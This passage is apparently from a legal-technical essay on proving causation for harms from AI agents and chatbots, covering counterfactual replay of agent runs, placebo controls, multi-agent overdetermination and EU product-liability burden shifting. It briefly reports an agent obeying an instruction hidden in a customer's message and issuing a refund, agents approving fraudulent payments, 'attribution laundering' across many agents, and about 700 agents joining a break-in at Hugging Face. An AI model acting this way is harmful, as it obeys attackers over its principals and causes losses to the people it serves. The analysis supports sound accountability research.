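Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A fraudster emails new bank details for one of them. At step 12 the agent reads the email and decides not to compare the details with the supplier's file, and at step 20 it pays the fraudster £50,000. The company sues the agent's developer, saying that the agent should always make that comparison. To test whether the missing check caused the loss, an investigator can do the following:

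1. Restore everything as it stood just before step 12, including the agent's messages, its files and the replies from its tools.
2. Replace the decision at step 12 with a check of the supplier's file.
3. Let the same agent carry on by itself until it finishes.
4. Repeat this many times, because the agent's later choices are partly random.
5. Do the same with the original decision in place, and compare how often the agent pays the fraudster.

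*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message and issues a refund. The money leaves the account at step 20, but by then the agent is only carrying out an earlier decision. Shah's software looks for that decision by making the agent decide again at each step and measuring how often the bad result still follows.

When an agent decides again at one step, it also decides again at every later step. If the payment agent restarts from step 3, when it was only sorting its inbox, it gets another chance to make the check at step 12, so step 3 will seem to matter even though it was harmless. To avoid this, Shah picks the latest step at which deciding again still makes a measurable difference.

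Shah tested the method on two small artificial models whose causes were known in advance. In one, the middle of three steps was decisive, and the software identified it. In the other, harm followed only if two steps both went wrong, and each mistake had a 30% chance of recurring when the step was redrawn. Redrawing either step alone would prevent the harm 70% of the time, so the two effects add up to 140%, but redrawing both would prevent it only 91% of the time. To divide the credit, Shah used the Shapley value, which averages the difference a step makes over every combination of the other steps. The software gave the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct 0.455 each, and gave the irrelevant third step about zero. These tests show that the calculation works on simple models, but not how well it finds the causes of real accidents.

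An expert could instead read the log, or have another AI model read it, and name the decisive step. Benchmarks score these diagnoses by comparing them with labels, but *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that such scores can be misleading. On three groups of failures collected from agents doing simulated customer-service tasks, a rule that always named the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time. In most cases the agent had given up, and by convention the label marked the point where it stopped. On the hand-made cases in Who&When, an older benchmark, the same rule was right only 12% of the time, which still beat the best result the benchmark's creators had reported for those cases.

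Naagarajan and Streif also used replay to check whether any single step had made the goal unreachable. They could confirm such a step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those 66 the last-step rule did little better than guessing. So if a court hears that an expert's method is "90% accurate" at finding the decisive step, it should ask how the decisive steps were identified when that accuracy was measured.

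### A second try can succeed by luck

If an investigator changes a step and the agent then succeeds, the success may be due to chance rather than the change. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, studied 536 failures by teams of agents doing tasks on the web. When they restarted the runs from the beginning with nothing changed, 6.9% of cases succeeded within three attempts. They also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

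One of the lucky successes came on a question about how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. The original fault was that the agents had not obtained the weather records, and they still lacked them on the rerun. This time they answered 30%, which counted as correct on the benchmark, while admitting that they had relied on general historical patterns.

To account for luck, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, compare each replay that changes an action with a paired placebo, which is a replay from the same step with the agent's original action. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents handle refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The software can restore any earlier state exactly. Thirteen AI models each examined 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action at one step in each run. The original agent then continued from that step five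 times with the replacement and five times with its own action. The proposal's score was the difference between the two success rates.

The agents succeeded in 55.8% of continuations with the replacements proposed by Grok 4.7, the best model. That was 51.3 percentage points higher than with the placebo. The placebo matters because agents can recover without help. They succeeded 27.7% of the time when the researchers replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step.

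In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Seven of the models replaced that email with a better one, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Another model tried to correct the run by changing the refund one step earlier. The agent never succeeded with that change, but succeeded three times out of five with the agent's original action.

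The last-step rule also does badly under this scoring. When Canale and Soulis made one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, always intervene at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

Without a placebo, replay results are much harder to interpret. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as responsible if any one of three replacements turns failure into success. If an agent has a one in five chance of succeeding by luck on each attempt, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time. The paper reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), but for three of its four sets of tasks, a model predicted the outcomes of reruns that were never carried out.

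Even a well-controlled repair doesn't show that the repaired step was the only cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step could lead to success, so both could be but-for causes. The repair also has to reflect something the defendant should have done. For example, a developer has no duty to build an agent that refuses every payment, even though such an agent would never pay a fraudster.

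The failures in this experiment were also unusually repeatable. Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and rarely recovered when they replayed its original action. Many lawsuits will concern rarer failures, which take far more reruns to study.

### From replay counts to a probability of causation

Suppose the investigator in the payment case runs 100 replays of each kind. With the original decision at step 12, the agent pays the fraudster in 60 of them. With the check in its place, it does so in 15. Tian and Pearl's lower limit for data without confounding then gives:

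probability of necessity ≥ (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75

The missing check is therefore at least 75% likely to have caused the loss, which meets the civil standard. If the agent still pays the fraudster in 40 of the 100 replays with the check, the lower limit is only 33%. The upper limit is 100% either way, so the second result doesn't establish whether the missing check probably caused the loss.

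These figures are also subject to sampling error. With 100 replays of each kind, the 95% interval for the 75% figure runs from about 59% to 85%, all of it above one half. With 20 of each and the same proportions, the interval would start at about 25%. Canale and Soulis used five continuations for each proposal, which is reasonable for an average over 62 failures but would be too few to decide one case.

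The harm doesn't have to be common in the replays. If the agent paid the fraudster in 2% of replays without the check and 0.1% with it, the lower limit would be 95%. A developer who argued that a 2% rate cleared the agent would be repeating the Post Office's mistake about Horizon. But measuring such small rates well would take thousands of replays. Two payments in 100 replays without the check and none in 100 with it would prove very little.

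### How closely can a replay match the event?

These reruns assume that the restored agent behaves like the original. Operators can set a language model's "temperature" to zero, which is supposed to remove the randomness from its choice of words. Even then, as Shah explains, a model on a provider's shared computers can give different answers to the same input, because the other requests a computer is handling can slightly change how it rounds numbers. Shah found that a model running alone on a local computer, with a fixed starting point for its random numbers, repeated its output exactly.

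Luan and colleagues found that, with the temperature at zero, full reruns reproduced the original failure 68% of the time. When they restored the recorded steps and resumed just before the failure, the figure rose to 81%. Some of the remaining differences had external causes. In one case, the agent's request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but was refused during the replay.

In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp, two researchers at Salesforce, proposed a reporting standard for this kind of evidence in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that anyone who attributes an agent's failure to part of its history should support the claim by rerunning the agent with that part changed, because someone reading the log can't tell whether it caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They also want each study to publish a "replay certificate",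 a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a reference run. None of the replay methods they reviewed had reported one.

Their own experiment used a fixed script in place of a language model, and tools that failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times from identical snapshots. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the live run in nine of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position too removed every difference.

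An expert who ran a replay five times and got the same result each time might therefore be repeating the same error. Comparing the replay with the log of the original event is a better check. However, the differences in this experiment never changed the final result, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences affect how a real model behaves.

They also distinguish exact replay from replay that need only match the original's probabilities. The comparison of 60 payments with 15 needs only the second kind, along with the same model, the same settings and realistic replies from the tools. Retracing a particular run word for word requires exact replay, which may be impossible for a model that only its provider can run.

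An investigator can rerun a failure only if the version of the model involved still exists. Canale and Soulis point out that an investigator can keep a fixed copy of a downloadable model, while providers change the models they host. This partly reverses Ramakrishnan's comparison of the two kinds of release, because hosted models leave better logs but downloadable ones are easier to rerun. In *Raine*, an expert would need the version of GPT-4o that Adam used and would have to get it from OpenAI.

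### What would have happened that time

Fresh replays show what tends to happen with and without the check, but not what would have happened on the day of the fraud if the agent had made the check and everything else, including its random choices, had been the same. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) makes this distinction, drawn from Judea Pearl's work on causation, between an intervention, which takes a fresh sample after a change, and a true counterfactual, which keeps the same random draws.

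Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 decides whether the agent pays the fraudster. Without the check, it pays if the number is below 0.60. With the check, there are two possible rules. Under the first, it pays if the number is below 0.15, and under the second, it pays if the number is above 0.85. Both rules produce about 15 payments in 100 replays, so replays with fresh numbers can't show which one is correct. But the agent paid on the day, without the check, so the number must have been below 0.60. Under the first rule, there is a 75% chance that the check would have prevented the payment, and under the second it would certainly have prevented it.

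Researchers address this problem by assuming a rule for how the software picks each word. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that it adds a random number to the score of each possible next word and picks the word with the highest total. The investigator works out which random numbers are consistent with the word in the log, then reruns the software with those numbers and a changed input. The recorded word can change only if the new input makes it less likely relative to some other word.

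This rule seems a sensible way to keep the imagined run close to the real one, but other rules fit the same frequencies, and no number of fresh replays can show which is right. The choice of rule also affects the result. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this one always makes the recorded word more likely than it would be in a fresh run. In a lawsuit the recorded words are usually the harmful ones, so the rule tends to help the defendant. For a single choice between paying and not paying, it gives exactly 75%, the lowest probability consistent with the replays.

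If the developer had saved the random numbers, an expert could reuse them. But the answer might then depend on whether the software listed "pay" before "don't pay", which is irrelevant to whether the developer should compensate anyone. Once the two runs contain different words, the same numbers are also used to make different choices. Shah says matching the random draws across such runs is hard and leaves it for later work. It seems better to report the whole range. A range of 75% to 100% is enough for a civil claim whichever rule is correct. If the range is 33% to 100%, the plaintiff has to rely on an assumption that replays can't test.

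### Replaying a conversation without its user

A conversation is harder to replay than a payment because a person writes half of it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took finished conversations, replaced one of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and replayed the user's later messages exactly as recorded. They looked at 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 64% of these, replacing at least one earlier reply improved the final result.

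They then compared 219 of these edits with unedited replays. The edited version did better in 57 cases, worse in 35 and the same in 127. The effects were also fairly unstable. When the researchers picked 60 edits with large effects and ran each three times at temperature zero, only 43 kept the same result, whether better, worse or unchanged.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that these replays leave out how a user would have reacted to a different reply. If the chatbot recommended two tablets in a replay of the poisoned user's conversation, the next recorded message might still be "OK, I've taken twelve", and the rest of the replay would follow a conversation that nobody would have had.

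Another language model could play the user, but the results may then depend on the choice of model. When Naagarajan and Streif changed the model that played the customer, one method's score for detecting failures from the text fell from 0.81 to 0.55, where guessing scores 0.5.

An expert can avoid the problem by replaying one answer at a time. In the *Raine* case, the expert could restore the conversation up to one of Adam's messages, bring back the old rule and record ChatGPT's replies over many runs. This would be good evidence about whether the rule change led to that answer, since the conversation before it would be the one that took place. It wouldn't show what Adam would have written after a different answer or whether he would have lived.

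### When removing one agent changes nothing

Replay can mislead when several agents work together. Suppose two of the company's agents approve the fraudulent payment, and either approval is enough. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If an investigator reruns the case without one agent, the other's approval still releases the money. Each agent therefore fails the but-for test, although together they caused the loss.

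Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, warn that someone could exploit this by spreading a harmful act over many interchangeable agents, which they call "attribution laundering". According to METR, an independent evaluator, about 700 AI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and removing any one of them would probably have made little difference.

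HANSARD is a design for keeping records of such systems and investigating them afterwards. Its investigators would compare the effect of removing all the agents at once with the effects of removing them one at a time:

synergy residual = (effect of removing all − sum of the effects of removing each) / effect of removing all

In the example, removing both agents always prevents the loss, but removing only one never does, so the residual is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the company needed both approvals, removing either agent would prevent the loss, and the residual would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1. A residual near 1 therefore indicates that tests on single agents will miss the cause.

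A backup agent creates a slightly different problem. Suppose only the first agent approves the payment, but the second would have approved it if the first had not. Removing the first agent appears to make no difference, because the second approves the payment in the replay. Sardianos and colleagues would keep the second agent inactive in the replay, as it was in the original run. Removing the first agent then prevents the payment, so the first agent counts as a cause.

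*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) proposes a similar system for robots and AI agents that give each other commands. If two commands were each enough to cause an accident, it gives each a grade of ½. These grades are neither probabilities nor shares of the compensation, and they don't have to add up to one. With 100 such commands, each would get 1/100, which a court could easily misread as almost no responsibility.

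Du and Chen tested Audita on simulated accidents based on public records of robot accidents, and it recovered the planted causes exactly. In 300 accidents for which nobody was responsible, it identified no culprit, while AI models that read the logs identified one every time. But Du and Chen built the benchmark themselves, and its correct answers follow the same theory of causation as their method. Their guarantees also assume that the agents influenced each other only through recorded messages. HANSARD has not been tested this way because it is only a design.

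Overdetermination is often not a problem in court if one company is responsible for all the agents. The court then asks whether the loss would have happened if the company had acted properly, so the replay should correct all of its agents together. Overdetermination remains a difficulty when the agents belong to different companies, and a plaintiff may then need the substantial-factor test.

### Is a rerun individualised evidence?

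Rerunning an episode repeatedly produces a frequency, like the chatbot's 2% failure rate, but largely avoids the problem of choosing a reference class. The replays use the same agent, email and files as the original episode, so nobody has to decide whether the payment belongs with all supplier payments or only with those that followed a change of bank details. The replays also seem to have the causal connection that Thomson required, because whatever makes the agent prone to pay the fraudster in them also helps explain why it did so in the original episode.

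The investigator still has to decide where to restart, what to change and whether the tools give their recorded replies or new ones. In the experiment with the missing email, moving the correction by one step and changing a different action turned an 80-point improvement into a 60-point loss. A party could try many replacements and show the court only the most favourable one, much as an expert might search through subgroups for a convenient risk ratio. To prevent this, the court could require both sides to agree on the replacement before anyone runs it, and to base it on what the plaintiff says the developer should have done.

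A more basic objection is that the replays would come out at 60 and 15 whether or not the check would have stopped this particular payment. They are therefore not sensitive to what the check would have done that day, although they are sensitive to whether it matters in this situation, since the two counts would have been about equal if it didn't. They also don't provide normic support, because if the agent would have paid the fraudster despite the check, that would be bad luck and need no special explanation. Lord Rodger could say, as he did about the missing showers, that the company has proved only that the missing check *probably* caused its loss.

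Better evidence than reruns may be impossible to get, which is a problem for this objection. No log can record what the agent would have done after a check it never made. If the agent's choices are truly random, there may be no fact to discover beyond a 15% chance that it would have paid anyway. A computer's random numbers usually come from a fixed sequence, so there may be a definite answer, but it could depend on something as arbitrary as the order of two words in a list. A rule that rejected reruns because of this objection would make it almost impossible to prove what a random system would have done.

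So a rerun is individualised evidence about the circumstances and statistical evidence about the outcome. That should be enough in a civil case if the replay is faithful and the result is well above one half. The objection also matters less when the counts differ more. If the agent paid the fraudster in 60 of 100 replays without the check and in none of 100 with it, then by the rule of three the true rate with the check would be at most about 3%, and the probability of necessity would be at least 95%.

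A rerun is much weaker as a substitute for a missing log. Suppose the company kept the poisoned user's questions but deleted the chatbot's answers, and the chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 400 of 1,000 reruns of that conversation. This 40% rate is a far better estimate of the chance that the user was given a dangerous dose than the general rate of 2%, but it can't show which answer the user received. The deleted answers would have been better evidence, and a court has good reason to ask why the company deleted them.

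## The EU Product Liability Directive and other ways of shifting the burden of proof

When a company has deleted its chatbot's answers and reruns can't show which one the user received, the user bears the loss by default, because the user carries the burden of proof. Lawmakers and judges have found several ways to move part of that burden to the company. The newest is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the EU's 1985 rules on defective products.

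The new directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 rules still govern older products. The date may be hard to apply to chatbots, because developers keep updating them. An update brings an old product under the new rules if it is a "substantial modification". Unless product-safety law sets its own threshold, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. It must also alter the hazard or raise the risk. An update that made a 2025 chatbot more dangerous could therefore qualify, but one that only made it safer probably would not.

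### Is a wrong dose a defective product?

Under the Directive, a manufacturer is liable for damage that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software counts as a product, including an AI system used over the internet, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which removes much of the foreseeability problem that Bathaee describes.

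Information, however, is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that advice to take a dangerous dose is also information. The user would answer that the complaint is about the software, which produced the advice and lacked a dosage check. The user's reading seems better, but the Directive doesn't settle the question.

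The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A business that sells an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The company whose agent paid £50,000 to a fraudster couldn't recover the money under the Directive.

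### Disclosure and presumptions

The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under Article 9, once a claimant has shown enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the company to compile its records into a form people can understand.

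Article 10 then lets the claimant prove one thing and have the court presume another:

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires. | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage. | Defect |
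| The product is defective, and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with" that defect. | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely. | Defect, causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption about typical damage turns evidence of general causation into provisional proof of specific causation. EU law used to be more cautious. In a 2017 case about a hepatitis B vaccine and multiple sclerosis, the Court of Justice let judges infer causation from facts such as how soon the illness followed the injection, even though medical research had not established a link. But it barred national law from treating a fixed list of such facts as automatic proof.

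A court that applied the presumption too early could make serious mistakes. On the less favourable assumptions in the opening example, only 17% of the poisoned users had received a dangerous answer, yet every poisoning is "consistent with" the chatbot's defect. A court should therefore require evidence that the chatbot gave this user the dose before presuming that the dose caused the poisoning. The Directive's preamble supports a stricter reading, because it refers to damage that the defect typically *causes*, judged mainly from similar cases.

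The presumption for excessive difficulty is the one most clearly aimed at AI. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and a claimant need not explain how the system works or prove that the difficulties exist. But the Directive doesn't define "likely". If it means more than 50%, the presumption will change little in Ireland, where a claimant already wins by showing that much. But the presumption could matter a great deal in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced that the claim is true.

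### The poisoned user's claim

The user could start with hospital records and a browser history that shows a visit to the chatbot shortly before the overdose. That would probably be enough for a court to order the company to disclose the conversation log, the test results and any documents about the missing dosage check. It is less clear that a court could order the company to rerun the conversation with the check in place, since the preamble mentions compiling available evidence but not creating new evidence by experiment.

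A log that contains a dangerous dose proves the output link. The user can then argue that the chatbot was defective because people are entitled to expect a chatbot that gives doses not to give a poisonous one. Showing that one wrong answer was an "obvious malfunction" would be as hard as it is under the American malfunction doctrine, since the Directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. The user also couldn't rely only on the company's later addition of a dosage check, because a better product doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. But once the user has established the defect, the court should presume the harm link, since dangerous doses typically cause poisoning.

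The company could rebut that presumption by showing that the user wrote "I've already taken twelve" before the chatbot recommended anything. It could also ask the court to reduce the compensation because the user was careless. A manufacturer escapes liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but this company's own test had found dangerous doses in 2% of conversations.

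Now suppose the company kept the user's questions but deleted the answers before the dispute began. Article 9 covers only evidence at the company's disposal, so the deletion may not count as a failure to disclose. The user would need the presumption for excessive difficulty, and reruns could help show that causation is likely. In the previous section's example, the chatbot gave a dangerous dose in 40% of reruns of this conversation. In a million such conversations, 400,000 users would be told a dangerous dose. Even if only one in 1,000 of them were poisoned, that would be 400 people, 40 of whom would have overdosed anyway. Another 60 of the 600,000 users who received safe answers would also be poisoned. The dangerous answer would have caused 360 of the 460 poisonings, or 78%.

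A German judge might not find 78% convincing, but could hardly deny that it makes causation likely. The company would then have to disprove causation without the log it had deleted.

### What the AI Act requires companies to log

The Directive's preamble treats a product that lacks legally required logging as breaching safety rules. That breach leads to a presumption that the product is defective, but not to a presumption about what the system told a particular user.

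The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" AI systems to automatically record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, throughout its lifetime. These records need not include the full text of every conversation. Providers of these systems, and the organisations that use them, must keep the logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and policing, and some medical devices, but usually not general chatbots.

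These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the resulting package delayed a core part of the Act. Even when the duties apply, a company could lawfully delete a log after six months, while an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

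The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims based on fault. If a claimant proved that the defendant was at fault and that the AI's output caused the damage, a court could in some circumstances have presumed the feature link, which is that the fault led to the output. The claimant would still have had to prove the output and harm links, so the proposal would have helped little when a log was missing or the cause of a death was uncertain. It could, however, have covered losses that the new product rules exclude, such as those from discrimination.

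The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the AI Act was enough. The Act can require a company to keep a log, but it doesn't provide compensation for an injury recorded in that log.

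### Needing evidence to get evidence

A claimant who must make a claim plausible before getting access to the evidence may need that evidence to do so. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, call this a "Catch-22". They studied disputes over AI and older automated systems. They started with cases they knew, a casebook and news reports, then looked for more by following citations and using AI legal research tools. This method is good for finding the arguments companies use, but it can't show how often claimants fail to get evidence, because the cases are not a random sample.

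TrueAllele is software that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Cen and colleagues examined all 24 proceedings in which a party disputed access to its source code, and found that courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one Californian case, the court reasoned that the defence expert's evident understanding of the general method reduced the need to see the code. But an expert who understood the method less well would presumably have struggled to explain why the code mattered.

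A New Jersey court did order access, partly because the defendant could point to a known fault in a similar program called FST. Experts had found the fault after an earlier court order opened FST's code to inspection. The program left out some genetic data in a way that could overstate the case against a suspect, and its published method had not revealed this.

Cen and colleagues list seven things to which the two sides usually have unequal access:

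- the model itself
- the data used to train and test it
- internal documents about its design
- logs of its use
- technical expertise
- computing power
- the software and other infrastructure needed to run tests

One kind of access to an AI model can often replace another. For example, if a company won't release the model's weights, an expert may learn just as much by running test questions through the model on the company's computers.

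They propose a three-part test for judges. First, the request goes further only if the claimant could not prove the case with the access they already have, but could prove it with access to everything the company has. Next, the judge weighs the benefit of the requested access against its risk for the company, and compares that ratio with the ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. For the poisoned user, that minimum might be running the recorded conversation on the same version of the chatbot with and without the check. Finally, the company can offer a less risky alternative if it would be equally useful.

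The final step is sensible, but the earlier ones have problems. A judge can't easily tell whether the company's evidence would prove the claim before anyone has seen it. A judge who applied the test strictly could also deny the Raine family the logs, because nothing in OpenAI's possession can prove what Adam would have done without ChatGPT. Cen and colleagues also measure benefit by what the claimant would have to spend to recreate the access, which makes sense for a model, but nobody can recreate a private conversation log.

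### Sindell: dividing the loss by market share

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages, while she was pregnant. Sindell later developed a tumour and blamed the drug. Around 200 companies had made DES, often to the same formula, and decades later she couldn't identify which one had made her mother's pills.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed the plaintiff to sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay its market share of her damages unless it proved that it could not have made the pills that harmed her. This avoids the all-or-nothing result in the Blue Bus case. If all the pills were equally dangerous, and a company that made 20% of them paid 20% of the damages in every case, its total payments would roughly match the harm its own pills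 caused.

The rule replaces only the proof of the output link. Sindell still had to prove that DES had caused her illness, and a user who could not identify which chatbot gave an answer would still have to prove that the answer caused the overdose.

Market-share liability also works less well for chatbots because they are not equally dangerous. Suppose one company's chatbot answers 80% of questions about medicines and gives a dangerous dose in 0.1% of its answers, while a rival's answers the other 20% and does so in 2%. In a million answers, the larger company's chatbot gives 800 dangerous doses and the rival's gives 4,000. Under a plain market-share rule, the larger company would pay 80% of the damages, although its chatbot gave 17% of the dangerous answers. A court could use shares of dangerous answers instead, but it would need failure rates measured the same way for both chatbots.

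*Sindell* gives companies a reason to keep logs. A developer pays nothing if it can show from its records that its chatbot never wrote the disputed text, but without records it has no way to show this.

### Teamsters and Workday: from a pattern to each person

In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government proved that a trucking company had systematically kept Black and Hispanic workers out of its better-paid long-distance driving jobs. In 1971, only 13 of its 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black or Hispanic, and witnesses described more than 40 specific incidents of discrimination. The US Supreme Court held that once the government had proved such a pattern, courts should presume that the company had rejected each Black or Hispanic applicant for these jobs because of discrimination. The company could then try to prove a lawful reason for each decision.

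The presumption doesn't mean that discrimination probably cost each applicant a job. Suppose an employer accepts 10% of white applicants and 5% of equally qualified Black applicants. It rejects 950 of 1,000 Black applicants but would have rejected 900 at the white acceptance rate, so discrimination explains only 50 of the 950 rejections, or about 5%. If the employer accepted 80% of white applicants instead, discrimination would explain 750 of the 950, or about 79%. The Supreme Court therefore had to rely on more than probability, and it also pointed out that the employer had already been shown to discriminate and had better access to the reasons for its own decisions.

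*Mobley v. Workday* could raise a similar problem for AI. Workday sells software that employers use to find, compare and rank job applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none, according to the May 2025 order in the case. That record is hard to interpret without knowing his chance of success per application. If each application had an independent 5% chance of success, 100 rejections would happen only 0.6% of the time, but with a 1% chance they would happen 37% of the time.

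Mobley's main theory is disparate impact, meaning the software disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it to. *Teamsters* was about intentional discrimination, so its presumption would not automatically apply. In the May 2025 order, Judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants over 40 join a collective age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she thought common evidence could show whether the system disadvantaged them, however much weight individual employers gave its recommendations. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring such age claims.

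More than 15,000 people have joined the group suing Workday. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI scored them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also opposed wider class claims over race, sex, age and disability. It says that two companies built the three disputed features and that each employer decides whether to switch them on. This is a dispute about the output link, because even a feature proven to be biased can't have harmed someone whose application it never processed. The hearing on the class claims is due in March 2027, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

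The applicants have had trouble getting the evidence they need. According to Cen and colleagues, the court accepted Workday's statement that it has no data from testing the model for bias. Workday withheld internal audits as legally privileged, and said the data on who applied and who advanced belongs to its customers, although it is stored on Workday's servers. Workday agreed to hand over some training data and documents about how its skills-matching tool works.

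If the applicants do prove a disparate impact, an expert could score each person's application again with a corrected version of the tool. This could be easier than rerunning a conversation with a chatbot, because an application is a fixed document. A higher score would still not prove that the employer would have hired that person, particularly if hundreds of people had applied for one job.

### Paying for a fraction of the loss

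Courts could instead award compensation in proportion to the probability of causation. The House of Lords did something similar in *Barker v Corus* (2006), which made each negligent employer in a mesothelioma case pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma within months. Under *Barker*, Enid Costello's employer would have paid roughly 15% of the damages rather than all of them.

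Proportional liability removes the sharp jump in compensation at a risk ratio of 2, and the total paid matches the harm caused when the probability is accurate. Suppose 100 people each lose £10,000 and a chatbot caused 75 of the losses, but nobody can tell which. If each person receives £7,500, the company pays £750,000, which equals the losses its chatbot caused.

But every individual award is wrong. The 75 people whom the chatbot harmed receive £2,500 too little and the other 25 receive £7,500 too much, so the errors total £375,000. If the company paid everyone in full, the only errors would be the £250,000 paid to the 25 people the chatbot had not harmed. A court that cares most about deterring companies has reason to prefer proportional awards, while one that wants to reduce errors in individual cases should keep the ordinary threshold.

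The method also needs a single probability, which the evidence may not supply. If replays show only that the probability of causation lies between 33% and 100%, the court has to choose a figure. Awarding 33% of the damages would make the company pay for no more than the replays prove, but could leave the victim with a third of what they deserve.

### Who should pay when nobody knows?

All these devices can make companies pay for harms they did not cause. That is a serious objection, but as in the Blue Bus case, the ordinary rule can leave victims uncompensated for harms a company did cause. The case for shifting the burden is strongest when the company has already sold a defective product or broken the law, and when it could have kept the missing evidence. It is much weaker when a careful company kept good records and the uncertainty is about what a person would have done.

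Critics can also object that people will stop investigating if they can win without knowing what happened. Claimants may well do less, but a company facing a presumption has to do more. The effect on logging depends on which rule applies. Suppose 100 poisoned users sue, the chatbot caused 40 of the poisonings, and complete logs would identify those 40. The figures are invented:

| Rule when causation is unknown | Full losses the company pays without logs | With logs |
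|---|---|---|
| The user must prove causation. | 0 | 40 |
| The company pays in proportion to the probability. | 40 | 40 |
| The court presumes causation unless the company disproves it. | 100 | 40 |

Under the ordinary rule, the company saves money by keeping no logs. Proportional liability removes that advantage but gives the company no reason to pay for logging. Only the presumption gives it a reason to keep logs, but those logs may include sensitive conversations that users might prefer it to delete.

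A presumption can also mislead later courts. Under the Directive, member states must publish final judgments from their higher courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database. Courts deciding what kind of damage a defect typically causes are supposed to look mainly at similar cases. If ten courts have presumed that a chatbot's defect caused a poisoning, and no company had the records to rebut the presumption, an eleventh court might treat those judgments as ten confirmed examples, even though they established liability without proof that the chatbot had caused the harm.
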